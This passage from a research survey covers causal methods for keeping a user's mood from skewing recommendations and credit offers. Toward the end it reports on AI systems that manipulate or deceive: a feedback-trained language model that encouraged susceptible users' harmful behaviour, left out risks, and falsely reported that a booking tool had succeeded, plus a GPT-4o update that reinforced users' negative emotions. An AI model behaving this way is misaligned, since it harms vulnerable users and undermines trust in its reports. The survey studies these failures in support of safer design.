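In a simulation with two periods, the stable feature matched the outcome 90% of the time, and the unstable one matched it 99.9% of the time in the first period and 70% in the second. Given only the time of each observation, ZIN was 85.4% accurate in the worst test condition, almost the same as IRM with the true periods. Ordinary training reached 57.3% and EIIL 16.8%. The choice of auxiliary record also affects accuracy. In a test on satellite data, ZIN predicted land cover in Africa from data on other continents with 66.1% accuracy when the auxiliary record was location and 62.5% when it was climate. Climate itself helps predict land cover, so it violates the first condition.

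For mood, the most obvious record is the hour, which also violates this condition. In the version of the running example with bills, 12.1% of late-night users with a bill due accept credit, compared with 7.8% at other times. The hour therefore adds information about acceptance, and ZIN would treat the bill as unstable. Any record linked to the share of distressed sessions would have the same effect, as exam periods did for IRM, so the date is suitable only if holidays do not change that share. Chen and colleagues object that nobody can verify such conditions without further assumptions, and a platform without mood labels could not check whether holidays improve people's mood.

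Even a suitable date does not separate mood from taste. Suppose the late-night listeners are night workers whose factory closes for two weeks in summer. During those weeks, other people listen late at night, and the hour no longer predicts who wants quiet songs. ZIN would detect the change and stop using the hour, and the night workers would lose their playlist for the rest of the year.

### Labels guessed by language models

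A language model can use knowledge that isn't in the log. *Improving Recommendation Fairness without Sensitive Attributes Using Multi-Persona LLMs* (Xin, Sun and colleagues, 2025) prompted a language model to guess users' gender from their film or music histories, answering as several characters, such as an anthropologist or a sociologist. A second stage estimated how often the guesses made as each character mistook one gender for the other, and trained the recommender to keep gender out of its user representations.

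The majority vote was right for 76.4% of film viewers and 71.5% of music listeners, while grouping users by similar behaviour was right for at most 58.5% and 63.0%. The film figure is less impressive than it sounds, since about 72% of the people in the full film dataset are men. With a standard recommender, the guesses still reduced an attacker's score from 0.716 to 0.597 on films and from 0.673 to 0.631 on music, where 0.5 is chance. The study also tested EIIL, which raised both scores slightly.

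Newer models would probably guess mood better when a user's history contains real evidence of it. When two explanations would produce the same history, the models could only distinguish them by using general knowledge, such as how common night work is. They would then be relying on that knowledge as an assumption in place of mood labels, and it may not fit this platform's users.

Xin and colleagues' correction for mistakes also assumes that each guess is independent of the user's profile once the true attribute is known. For mood, this would mean that a calm new parent playing lullabies at 2 a.m. is no more likely to be labelled "distressed" than a calm user at noon. Suppose instead that the model labels every late-night session "distressed". Its error rate for calm users is 100% at night and zero by day, with an average of 20%. Applying that average to everyone leaves the late-night mistakes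 in place, and the recommender then learns to hide the parent's taste as though it were distress.

### Asking some of the users

The most direct substitute for a full set of mood labels is to ask a sample of consenting users how they feel. As with the playlist, the replies would also help show whether distress or night work drives the borrowing. Calm users awake at 2 a.m. accept credit 4% of the time if distress is the cause, and 9.1% of the time if the cause is night work unrelated to mood. In 500 such sessions, that is 20 acceptances versus about 45.

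The estimate then depends on who replies. Suppose 10% of distressed late-night users answer the question and 40% of all other users do. Out of 1,000 sessions, the platform might get replies from 24 distressed users at night and 24 by day, and from 56 calm users at night and 224 by day. It would conclude that 30% of late-night sessions are distressed, when the true figure is 63%. Weighting the replies by hour would not correct this, because distressed and calm users reply at different rates during the same late-night hours.

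A platform with labels for some users can use them to guess the rest. In *Fair Recommendations with Limited Sensitive Attributes*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied how to do this when the guesses are often wrong. The simple approach trains a classifier on the labelled users, treats its guesses for the others as true, and penalises any difference in average predicted rating between the groups. Their robust version penalises the largest such difference across all distributions of users within a certain distance of the guessed one. They set that distance by the classifier's error rate on labelled users it has not seen.

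They tested both approaches on gender. With labels for only 10% of film viewers, the difference in average predicted rating between genders was 0.0225 without correction, 0.0095 with the simple approach and 0.0034 with the robust one. With labels for everyone, it was 0.0009. On a video platform, where gender was harder to guess, the simple approach was slightly worse than no correction (0.0073 compared with 0.0068), while the robust one reached 0.0019. These reductions came with a 1% to 2% increase in prediction error.

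In tests with deliberately introduced mistakes, the simple approach lost its advantage over using only the known labels once more than 20% of the guesses were wrong. In the running example, guessing mood from the hour alone would be wrong in exactly 20% of sessions. The robust version's guarantee would not apply either, because it requires the guesses to have the right overall proportions, and guessing from the hour would label 38% of sessions distressed when only 30% are. The error rate would understate the problem, since 37% of the sessions guessed to be distressed are calm.

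The robust version also enforces independence, so it would penalise the playlist for new parents even though mood plays no part in that choice. It would penalise both the difference in reach implied by the guessed moods and the larger difference there would be if more of the parents were distressed than the classifier guessed.

Even accurate mood labels for every session would not show whether distress itself leads users to accept credit. Suppose half of the distressed sessions and a tenth of the calm ones come from people who have just lost a job. These people accept credit 22% of the time and everybody else 2% of the time, whatever their mood. Distressed users then accept 12% of the time and calm users 4%, but the same rates could arise if distress had weakened their judgement. To distinguish the two explanations, the platform would also need to record job loss. It could then compare distressed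 and calm users who had lost their jobs, and equal acceptance rates would suggest that their borrowing had little to do with how they felt.

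## Path-specific causal effects

Path-specific causal methods can remove the effect of mood along some causal routes and keep it along others. They do this by giving mood one value along the first set of routes and a different value along the rest. For example, suppose a platform asks a sample of users about their moods, also records job losses, and concludes that distress itself makes people more likely to accept credit. It could then remove this effect from its credit model and leave its playlist model unchanged. People still have to decide which routes are legitimate, and the platform must know or assume more about cause and effect than adversarial training or invariant risk minimisation requires.

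### Direct and indirect effects

Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, discusses a contraceptive pill that may cause blood clots. The pill could raise the risk of clots directly but also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which can itself cause clots. Comparing women who take the pill with women who don't would mix the two effects.

Pregnancy is the mediator here. A researcher can isolate the pill's direct effect by imagining that the cause changes while the mediator stays fixed. Fixing the mediator at the same level for everybody gives what Pearl calls the controlled direct effect. Keeping each person's mediator at the level it would have had without the cause gives the natural direct effect. Only the natural direct effect has an indirect counterpart, because fixing variables cannot block the direct path from cause to outcome.

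Distress could also lead people to borrow in two ways. It could weaken their judgement, and it could make them miss shifts and lose pay, which would give them a sound reason to borrow.

| | Distressed | Calm |
|---|---|---|
| Lost pay this week | 40% | 10% |
| Would accept credit after losing pay | 21% | 13% |
| Would accept credit otherwise | 6% | 3% |

These figures average out to the usual acceptance rates of 12% and 4%. Let Y be 1 if a user would accept the offer, Z be 1 if they have lost pay, and E be the average over users. The two natural effects of distress are:

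- Direct: E[Y(distressed, Z(calm))] − E[Y(calm, Z(calm))] = 7.5% − 4% = 3.5 points.
- Indirect: E[Y(calm, Z(distressed))] − E[Y(calm, Z(calm))] = 7% − 4% = 3 points.

Y(calm, Z(distressed)) is a nested counterfactual, with one hypothetical inside another. It is what a user would do if they weighed the offer as they do when calm, but had lost pay whenever distress would have made them lose it. Its average is 0.4 × 13% + 0.6 × 3% = 7%. Both formulas measure change from calm, the reference value.

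Distress raises acceptance by 8 points, but the two effects sum to only 6.5. The remaining 1.5 points arise only when both routes operate, because losing pay raises acceptance more among distressed users. A linear model has no such remainder.

A company that accepts lost pay but not weakened judgement as a reason to borrow would use the calm column for everybody. It would predict 13% for users who have lost pay and 3% for the rest. With its 6% threshold, it would show the offer to 40% of distressed users and 10% of calm ones. Distress would still affect who sees the offer, but only through lost pay.

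Pearl extended the idea to any set of paths. The analyst marks each arrow in the causal graph as open or blocked, and each variable's equation v = f(a, b, u) becomes v = f(a, b(calm), u). Here a stands for the causes that arrive along open arrows, b for those along blocked arrows, and u for everything else about the user. The term b(calm) gives the values the blocked causes would have had if the user had been calm. As *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) points out, the two hypothetical settings may be incompatible, because nobody can be calm and distressed at the same time.

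### What the reference value does

In the original example, the company objects to mood influencing the credit offer through any path, but accepts any influence on the playlist. For credit, it predicts what users would do if they were calm, while it still uses the hour to make predictions for the playlist.

| Predicted acceptance | Late at night | At other times | Who sees the item |
|---|---|---|---|
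| Credit, mood's route open | 9.1% | 4.8% | Late-night users |
| Credit, mood set to calm | 4% | 4% | Nobody |
| Credit, averaged over moods | 6.4% | 6.4% | Everybody |
| Credit, mood set to distressed | 12% | 12% | Everybody |
| Playlist, mood's route open | 38.9% | 22.9% | Late-night users |

With mood set to calm, nobody gets the credit offer, but the playlist still reaches 80% of distressed users and 20% of calm ones. By contrast, a system independent of mood showed everybody the offer and nobody the playlist. If an accepted offer is still worth $10 and the slot 60 cents, withdrawing the offer costs the platform about $116 per 1,000 sessions.

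In the three rows that block mood's route to credit, mood has no influence on who sees the offer, but only one of the three protects anybody. Blocking a route guarantees that distressed and calm users get the same treatment, and the reference value determines what that treatment is. A model that has only lost the ability to detect mood uses the average, which still includes the distressed users' 12%.

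Calm is a sensible reference value for credit because people probably judge an interest rate better when they are calm. It would be a bad reference value for a crisis line, which calm users hardly ever need, so the company would have to let users' actual emotional state affect whether they are shown the crisis line. Calm is also harder to defend as the reference value for someone with long-term depression, who may have too few calm evenings for the company to infer much about what they want.

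With mood set to calm, the platform still offers credit to some users. If it also logs whether a bill is due, calm users accept credit 7% of the time with a bill and 1% without one, so the offer still reaches the half of users who have a bill. Distressed users in this half accept it 15% of the time. Per 1,000 sessions, they accept 22.5 offers, compared with 10.5 if they had been calm. The method prevents the platform from choosing people because they are distressed, but it can't prevent distress from affecting whether people accept an offer they see for another reason.

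### When data can settle the question

Nobody observes a nested counterfactual, because it combines two moods in one session. Researchers can calculate its average from ordinary data only under certain assumptions, which Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, set out clearly. The main one is sequential ignorability, which has two parts:

- Among users with the same recorded background, mood is as good as random. It is unrelated to how they would respond to either mood.
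- Among users with the same background and mood, the mediator is as good as random. Whether someone has lost pay is unrelated to how readily they would accept credit with or without the loss.

Every combination that the calculation uses must also occur in the data. If no calm user ever lost pay, nothing would reveal how such a user responds to a credit offer. When the assumptions hold, the average is

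P(Y(calm, Z(distressed)) = 1) = Σ P(Y = 1 | calm, z) × P(z | distressed),

where the sum runs over the values z of the mediator. This is the sum that gave 7% above. A platform with recorded background facts would do the calculation within each group of similar users and then average the groups.

The second part of ignorability has to hold even between different hypothetical moods. Researchers cannot check this with an ordinary randomised trial, because each person is in only one condition. Pearl notes that they would have to test the same people both with and without the treatment.

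Even without hidden common causes, the effect along some sets of routes can't be determined from the data. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) shows that this happens when the cause reaches some variable W along an open route, and W then reaches the outcome along both an open route and a blocked one. W is called a recanting witness because the two routes require conflicting values of W. In the paper's medical example, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which affects survival both directly and by leading doctors to prescribe antibiotics. If researchers block only the route through antibiotics, pneumonia is the recanting witness.

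Poor sleep could have this role in the effect of mood. Suppose distress makes people sleep badly, and poor sleep makes them want a calming-music subscription but also weakens their self-control. The company wants to allow the effect through wanting the music and block the effect through weakened self-control. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that people subscribe only if they want the music and have weakened self-control, and that poor sleep always causes both. Two-thirds of users sleep badly when distressed and one-third when calm.

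The company then needs to know how many people would sleep badly in both moods. If distress only ever makes sleep worse, the answer is one-third, and the nested prediction is 33%. If distress instead reverses everybody's sleep, so that bad sleepers sleep well and good sleepers sleep badly, the answer is zero. An experiment that assigned moods at random would find the same rates of bad sleep in both cases, two-thirds when distressed and one-third when calm. Avin and colleagues built their proof on two models with these frequencies. With a 30% threshold, the company would offer the subscription to everyone in the first case and to no one in the second.

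They also proved that, without hidden common causes, the pattern is the only obstacle to determining an effect from experiments. Every effect that experiments can determine is equivalent to one that blocks only arrows leaving the cause. The credit offer and the playlist easily meet this condition because they are separate outcomes and mood takes a single value for each. A product that people want for both good and bad reasons, such as the subscription, is more likely to violate it.

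*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) avoids nested counterfactuals and frames mediation as questions that a future randomised trial could answer. A platform could apply this by looking for a change that affects only one causal path. For example, making people wait an hour before subscribing might restore their self-control without reducing their wish for quiet music, and a trial could measure how many still subscribed. The platform would have to assume that the wait did not affect their wish for quiet music.

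### Hidden causes of mood and taste

A hidden common cause of mood and subscribing violates sequential ignorability in a simpler way, because mood is then not as good as randomly assigned. In the subscription example, suppose the company now blocks every route from mood to subscribing. New parents again account for 20% of distressed sessions and 5% of calm ones, and they subscribe 60% of the time, compared with 10% for other people, whatever their mood. Setting mood to calm should change nothing, so the right prediction is the overall average of 14.8%. A platform that does not know who has a baby would use the rate among calm users, 12.5%, and underestimate demand because few of its calm users are parents.

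For credit offers, the mistake can reverse the decision. In the example where job loss explained all the borrowing, calm users accepted 4% of the time only because few of them had lost a job. If everybody were calm, 6.4% would accept, since the job losses would remain. A platform that mistook 4% for the acceptance rate if everybody were calm would withdraw the offer, even though mood had no effect on acceptance.

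If the company leaves the causal path from mood to the playlist open, parents keep their music whether or not the platform knows about the baby. The confounding does harm only where the company blocks a path, which is a clear advantage over requiring independence.

A company that suspects a hidden cause can calculate how strong it would have to be to change the decision. Suppose a share s of the 8-point gap in acceptance rates between distressed and calm users comes from hidden causes such as job loss, and the rest from distress. If everybody were calm, 4% + 0.3 × s × 8% would accept credit. This reaches the 6% threshold when s is five-sixths. To withdraw the offer, the company only needs to believe that hidden causes explain less than five-sixths of the gap.

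Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, developed this type of analysis for counterfactually fair predictors. They argue that data usually cannot reveal the strength of hidden confounding, so an analyst should vary it instead of trying to learn it. One of their tests predicts law students' first-year grades from earlier grades and an admission test, without any influence of race. The procedure has four steps:

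- Fit a causal model that assumes no hidden confounding, and train the predictor on the parts of the grades and test scores that the model leaves unexplained.
- Assume that those unexplained parts have a correlation p, and fit a second model on that basis.
- Use the second model to generate the grades and scores each student would have had with a different race.
- Measure the average squared change in the predictor's output, which would be zero if the first model were right.

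An analyst can raise p step by step, or find the smallest p that produces an unacceptable amount of unfairness and ask experts whether that much confounding is plausible. With three or more confounded variables, the worst case may not occur when every correlation is at its limit, so Kilbertus and colleagues search for the worst combination of correlations within that limit.

On the law-school data, unfairness jumped as soon as p moved away from zero, rose only gradually between about 0.1 and 0.9, and increased again near 1. The researchers suspect that small errors in the causal model caused the initial jump and numerical problems caused the final rise. At every p, the fair predictor scored better than one trained on all the data and one that left out only race. However, the researchers scored these other two predictors by their distance from the fair predictor's outputs, which is a slightly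 different measure from the one they used for the fair predictor.

The procedure would need changes for mood, because its equations are simplified so that nothing else in the model causes the protected attribute. This is reasonable for race, but job loss and the birth of a child affect mood. In addition to the confounding between features, the analyst would have to vary the confounding between mood and the features, as the calculation with s does.

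Other researchers calculate the range of answers consistent with the data. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) does this for several measures of fairness, including nested counterfactuals. Yan and colleagues do it for harm to individuals, which they separate by causal path. Even a perfect experiment leaves such harm uncertain. For example, if 12% of users would accept credit when distressed and 4% when calm, the share who would accept only when distressed could be anywhere from 8%, if everyone who would accept when calm would also accept when distressed, to 12%, if none of them would.

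Measuring harm separately for each causal path can reveal harm that doesn't show up in the total. In one of Yan and colleagues' examples, a treatment harms half of a population directly and helps them indirectly, and does the reverse for the other half. Each path harms half the people, even though nobody is worse off overall.

### A recommender that keeps some routes

*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness for Recommender Systems* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct application of path-specific effects to recommenders. It deals with recorded traits such as race, gender and age. A shop that recommends chopsticks to East Asian customers may be responding to a real preference, while other recommendations rest on offensive stereotypes. Earlier fair recommenders removed both influences. Zhu and colleagues try to remove only the influence of stereotypes, without labels that distinguish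 the two.

Their causal graph represents a user with two hidden mediators. The fair mediator F contains interests that the trait may legitimately influence and interests unrelated to it. The biased mediator B contains every other indirect influence of the trait, including stereotypes and the effects of earlier biased recommendations. Influence through B counts as unfair, as does any direct effect of the trait on the user's ratings.

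For a user with trait s, let R be the ratings and s′ another value of the trait. The path-specific bias is

E[R(s′, F(s), B(s′))] − E[R(s, F(s), B(s))].

The first term is what the user's ratings would be if the trait were s′ along the unfair routes and still s along the fair one, and the second is the user's actual ratings. A system that predicts ratings from F alone has no such bias, because changing the trait along the unfair routes cannot affect its predictions. Removing every trace of the trait also avoids the bias, but it removes the trait's fair influence too, as in the chopsticks example.

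The method tells F from B using items that some users have reported as unfair recommendations. By assumption, only B leads to these reports in the graph, so whatever predicts them belongs in B. The reports cover fewer than 0.4% of user-item pairs in the three datasets.

Their implementation, PSF-VAE, compresses and reconstructs each user's history much as MultVAE does. It works as follows:

- One encoder estimates F and another estimates B, both from the user's ratings and recorded traits. The encoder for B does not take the reports as input, so it also works for users who have made none.
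- Training rewards the network for reconstructing ratings from F and B together, and for predicting the reported items from B alone. For users without reports, it drops the second reward. It also penalises values of F and B that stray from a standard bell curve.
- An adversary tries to predict B from F and the trait, and the encoder for F learns to defeat it.
- The system discards B and trains a new predictor on F alone.

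The adversarial step resembles the training meant to hide gender or mood, but here the adversary already receives the trait. The encoder therefore doesn't need to remove the trait from F, only any information about B beyond what the trait reveals.

Zhu and colleagues used three datasets. Two are partly simulated, because real data don't show which influences are fair. For these, the researchers started with film ratings by 6,000 MovieLens users and video-game ratings by 7,253 Amazon users, then generated the traits, mediators, ratings and unfair items. The third contains job advertisements for 8,896 LinkedIn users, with age, gender and education as sensitive traits. The researchers used advertisements that users dismissed as a proxy for unfair ones. To protect privacy, they trained a generative model on the LinkedIn records and ran the experiments on its output.

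Each cell of the table gives two percentages. The first is recall, the share of a user's held-out items that appear in the top 20 recommendations. The second is the hit rate on unfair items in the top ten. A good system has high recall and a low hit rate on unfair items.

| System | Video games | Films | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the traits | 27.8 / 3.15 | 56.9 / 9.53 | 20.6 / 7.18 |
| Leaves the traits out | 24.5 / 2.97 | 54.9 / 9.38 | 16.7 / 7.03 |
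| Removes all influence of the traits | 22.9 / 2.74 | 53.0 / 8.86 | 15.7 / 5.91 |
| PSF-VAE | 26.9 / 2.88 | 56.0 / 9.04 | 20.2 / 6.47 |

PSF-VAE is a compromise between the system that uses the traits and the one that removes all their influence. It keeps 77% to 93% of the first system's recall advantage and achieves 56% to 73% of the second's reduction in unfair items. A simpler method, which deletes items that similar users have reported, kept slightly more recall but removed far fewer unfair items. Stopping the trait-using system's training early also gave a worse result on jobs, so PSF-VAE's lower hit rate there is not simply due to learning less.

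The improvement in fairness is small. Even removing all influence of the traits lowers the hit rate on jobs only from 7.18% to 5.91%, so most unfair items seem to reach users for other reasons. On video games, PSF-VAE and the system that leaves the traits out differ by 0.09 percentage points, which is less than the variation of about 0.3 points in each system's results between random splits of the data. The difference is clearer for jobs, but people may dismiss a job advertisement for reasons unrelated to fairness, such as the commute.

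Each part of the method contributes a little. The hit rate on jobs rose from 6.47% to 6.60% without the adversary, and to 6.75% when the system modelled B only for users with reports. Making the whole representation independent of the reported items, with no separate B, lowered the hit rate to 6.14% but also reduced recall from 20.2% to 18.7%.

In the main tests on simulated data, 30% of the training users had known unfair items. When the researchers increased this share, the system generally recommended fewer unfair items but was slightly less accurate. It still worked reasonably well when few users had known unfair items, which matters for any company that would have to rely on volunteers to report them.

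The simulation has a flaw that matters for mood. A hidden factor drives both F and B, and the traits only summarize that factor. Changing someone's traits would therefore change neither mediator, even though both correlate with the traits. Unless the summary captures the whole factor, F and B also remain related among users with the same traits. The adversary then removes part of F, which for a new parent could be the taste for quiet songs, only because that part shares a cause with B.

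### Replacing recorded traits with a changing mood

PSF-VAE uses the sensitive trait in both encoders and in the adversary, so it cannot run as designed on a log without mood labels. Its reports of unfair items are easier to adapt. A company could replace them with purchases that users later regretted, and train B to predict regret. This would need no mood labels, and regret is closer than distress to what the company objects to. But B would then reflect everything that leads to regret, such as poorly fitting shoes, so the company could no longer say that it had isolated an effect of mood.

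Another difficulty is that a distressed borrower who accepts a loan one evening may regret it only weeks later, whereas a user can object to a stereotyped recommendation as soon as it appears. Like the deconfounded recommender, PSF-VAE infers one set of values from a user's whole history, which is too coarse to track changes in mood.

Ignorability is also more doubtful for mood than for race or gender. Race and gender come before almost everything else in a person's record, so few hidden factors can cause both the trait and the behaviour. But losing a job, falling ill or having a baby can change both mood and behaviour in the same week.

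Mood, however, changes within the same person. Pearl's remark that researchers can seldom test the same people under both conditions therefore applies much less to mood, because a platform with mood labels could compare a user's distressed evenings with their calm ones. This comparison would cancel out the user's lasting tastes, but not the effects of a job loss that happened between those evenings.

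Suppose late-night users accept the credit offer more often only because more of them are distressed. The platform can then use the log to decide whether to withdraw the offer, even without any labels. Daytime users include both calm and distressed people, and distressed people accept more often, so the acceptance rate among calm users is at most the daytime rate of 4.8%. This is below the 6% threshold, so the platform can withdraw the offer without knowing that the true rate is 4%. But if night work explains the gap, setting mood to calm leaves late-night acceptance at 9.1%.

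Recent work has mostly developed path-specific analysis in settings other than targeting. *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (2025) applies it with several mediators to hospital decisions, where staff record readings such as blood oxygen. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) measures harm along inadmissible routes with repeated simulated interventions and a sensitivity analysis, but leaves institutions to decide which routes are admissible. *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* (2026) still aims for recommendations that would not change with any demographic label, which would also block the legitimate routes.

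All these calculations become harder when one session affects the next. Luo and colleagues explain that causal inference treats the same user at a different time as a different unit, and that the standard assumptions require that what happens to one unit not affect another. A playlist that helps someone sleep on Monday may change their mood on Tuesday, which would violate this requirement. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) add in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* that, in the systems they study, experiments cannot determine path-specific effects over more than one time step without further assumptions.

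## Training objectives that ignore effects through a user's mood

A recommender that serves the same people every evening can change their mood as well as respond to it. The credit model in the running example took each user's mood as given. A platform that also chooses what people see earlier in the evening could profit from making them feel worse.

In the version of the example where half of the users have a bill due, the model shows credit offers to everyone with a bill due and to late-night users without one. Per 1,000 sessions, these offers earn about $171 more than other ads would in the same slots. If showing an upsetting post early in the evening instead of a neutral one raises the share of distressed sessions from 30% to 50%, the offers earn $285 more than other ads would. Even if its developers told it nothing about mood, a system trained to maximise revenue over the whole evening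 would learn to show the upsetting post unless the post cost more than the $114 difference, for example in lost clicks.

### Causing distress and responding to it

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) define the two ways in which a system can gain from a variable such as mood. They use causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs that also mark the system's decisions and the utility it is trained to maximise. An arrow into a decision means that the system has that information when it decides. The platform's two decisions give two paths:

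- mood → late-night browsing → credit decision
- choice of post → mood → acceptance → revenue

A system has an instrumental control incentive on mood if it could change its expected utility by using its decision to change mood alone. Formally, for every optimal policy there is a decision d such that E[U(M(d))] ≠ E[U], given what the system observes, where U is the utility and M(d) is the mood that d would produce. A diagram allows this incentive exactly when it has a directed path from the decision through mood to the utility, as it does when the decision is the choice of post.

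A system has a response incentive on mood if, under every optimal policy, some change in mood would change the decision. A diagram allows a response incentive if a directed path from mood to the decision remains after removing the arrows from any information that cannot improve the decision. Late-night browsing provides such a path because it helps predict acceptance. Everitt and colleagues proved that a response incentive on a sensitive trait exists exactly when all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair. A platform with a response incentive on mood therefore has to give up some revenue to make its decisions counterfactually invariant.

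A system can benefit from a mood without having an incentive to control it. A lender might do well when the news is gloomy, but it cannot make the news gloomy. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who can affect attendance by putting a lecture online but cannot affect how many students are ill.

The diagrams show which incentives are possible but not how strong they are. They also show that a system can have an incentive to upset people even when it isn't selling credit. Everitt and colleagues note that it may be easier to predict what an emotional user will click on, so a recommender could get more clicks by showing posts that provoke strong emotions. They suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, so that it gets no reward for changing those opinions.

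### Holding mood to its natural course

Farquhar and colleagues generalised this idea. They call part of a system's environment delicate if it is both subtle (it is hard to say which values to reward) and manipulable (deliberate influence on it can easily do harm). Mood is both. A rule that rewarded cheerfulness would penalise a sad film that the viewer was glad to have watched, and the upsetting post shows how a system could benefit from manipulating mood.

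Their method leaves the reward alone and changes how training calculates an action's value:

- Ordinary objective: E[U(a, Z(a))]
- Path-specific objective: E[U(a, Z(ā))]

Here a is the action under consideration, ā is a default action, and Z is the trajectory of the delicate state afterwards. Later actions follow the policy the system currently expects to use. The path-specific objective is a nested counterfactual, like those used to remove mood's effect on a decision, but it blocks paths that start from the system's action instead of the user's mood.

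With the neutral post as the default, training scores the upsetting post as if users would still be distressed in 30% of sessions. Credit offers earn $171 in this calculation whichever post is shown, so the upsetting post's only possible advantage is any extra clicks it gets itself. The system also gets no reward for improving a user's mood, for example with a playlist that helps a distressed user sleep.

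Nobody observes how a user's mood would have developed under the default, so the designers have to fill it in. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways:

- Policy baseline: simulate how the state would develop if a trusted policy, such as random recommendations, made the choices.
- State baseline: apply a rule for how the state usually changes, for example that a certain share of distressed people feel better by morning.
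- Fixed state: assume that the state stays as it is now.

They consider the policy baseline the most principled, but it requires a good simulation of the users. A fixed state is a poor approximation of mood beyond a few hours, because the system would plan tomorrow's offers as if the user were still as distressed as tonight. Whichever method the designers choose, the mood value they substitute must not depend on the system's action, or the system will again have an incentive to control the user's mood.

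### An ice cream and a simulated recommender

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the objective on an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. The agent can push the person into a river, which earns nothing in itself but clears the path. A standard agent pushes the person and takes the short way, while an agent trained with the person's position as the delicate state takes the long way.

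The researchers then made the agent act at random 10% of the time. Its random moves sometimes pushed the person into the river. When that happened, the agent deliberately took the short way, and its average score rose to 1.43. Farquhar and colleagues think this flexibility is often desirable. The person is already in the river, and walking along the empty path does them no further harm.

Taking advantage of a user's distress is itself the harm, even if the platform didn't cause it. The path-specific objective removes only the gain from causing distress, so the platform can still profit from distress that already exists. In the running example, many users are distressed before the platform does anything, and the credit offer still goes disproportionately to them. The platform may also show the upsetting post simply because people click on it. When it later decides who sees the credit offer,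 it treats the extra distress as given and earns the full $285.

The other experiment used a simulated recommender with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users became more interested in whatever topics they were shown, and those who clicked came back more often. Every ten steps, training replaced the worst recommenders with copies of the best. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences, but not their loyalty, as delicate, because a recommender may legitimately earn loyalty through good service.

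Across 100 runs with different random seeds, all three ways of filling in the preferences slowed preference drift by similar amounts, though the policy baseline slowed it slightly more than the others. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Preferences still drifted, as they did somewhat even with random recommendations. Accurate recommendations changed them faster because they showed users the same topics more often.

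### Whether mood is stable

The remaining drift is a side effect, and the method is safe only if such effects on the delicate state are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues call a state stable when it meets this condition. They compare a state that is stable but manipulable to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already withstand influence from many directions, but they see no way to prove that a state is stable.

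One reason to think mood is stable is that it usually recovers. People often hear gloomy songs and see annoying posts without lasting distress. However, a recommender that responds to mood can interfere with recovery. If a sad user is most likely to click on sad posts, and those posts prolong the sadness, an accurate recommender will keep the user sad even though it gains nothing from the sadness. Mood is probably stable enough for most people and single recommendations, but much less so for a distressed person whose whole feed follows their mood.

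According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, unintentionally made the model validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and reinforce their negative emotions. The company's tests had generally looked good, and it withdrew the update within days. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably contributed to the problem. The episode is therefore not clear evidence of a side effect in Farquhar and colleagues' sense. If agreeing with angry users made them angrier and also won their approval, the training would have created a control incentive.

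Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, also objected that if the delicate variable is correlated with something that still counts towards the reward, a system can learn to act as though it were manipulating the delicate variable on purpose. Everitt's team replied that removing a control incentive was never meant to rule out influence as a side effect. Armstrong and Gorman considered the problem more serious because the influence can be systematic.

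The hour of a session could cause this problem for a platform that has no mood labels. Suppose the platform holds its estimate of mood fixed but treats the hour as an ordinary fact about the session. The upsetting post increases late-night sessions from 380 to 500 per 1,000, and the credit model predicts higher acceptance at night. Training would then attribute about $26 per 1,000 sessions to the post, although mood was supposed to have no influence. To prevent this, the platform would have to calculate what the hour would have been if the post had not affected the user's mood.

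A reply to Armstrong and Gorman's post gives an example where the method does help. A system plans five links to show a user in a row. Users click each cat link with a 50% chance and leave if they don't. They click a first panda link with only a 40% chance, but anyone who does becomes fascinated by pandas and clicks all the rest. Panda links get an average of 2 clicks per user and cat links slightly under 1, so an ordinary system shows pandas. A system that ignores its influence on users' interests shows cats. Similarly, a platform using this method would have less reason to give up clicks early in the evening to put users in a mood to click more later.

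### Language models that single out susceptible users

Language models have learned to exploit vulnerabilities that users already had. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as taking drugs. Most users rated sound advice highly, but a "gameable" minority gave high ratings for encouragement to give in. Background text described the gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot.

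Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the text didn't reveal that these users were gullible, as long as something else distinguished them from other users. This is good evidence of a response incentive, because the users were susceptible before the model replied and the model received more reward by adapting to that. A user's messages can reveal a passing mood as well as a lasting trait like gullibility.

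Two of the study's other settings are closer to control incentives. In one, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and rated the rest of the conversation more highly if they went ahead. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead. In the other, the model learned to tell users that a booking tool had worked when it had failed. A path-specific objective could help in these settings if it treated the user's choice or beliefs as delicate. It would do little to protect the therapist's gameable users, who wanted encouragement before the model wrote anything.

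The usual safeguards did not solve the problem. Safety examples had little effect on the therapy chatbot even when they made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations with another language model worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot replaced lies with subtler attempts to talk users out of booking. Williams and colleagues also doubt that existing proposals, including path-specific objectives, are enough without unrealistic assumptions.

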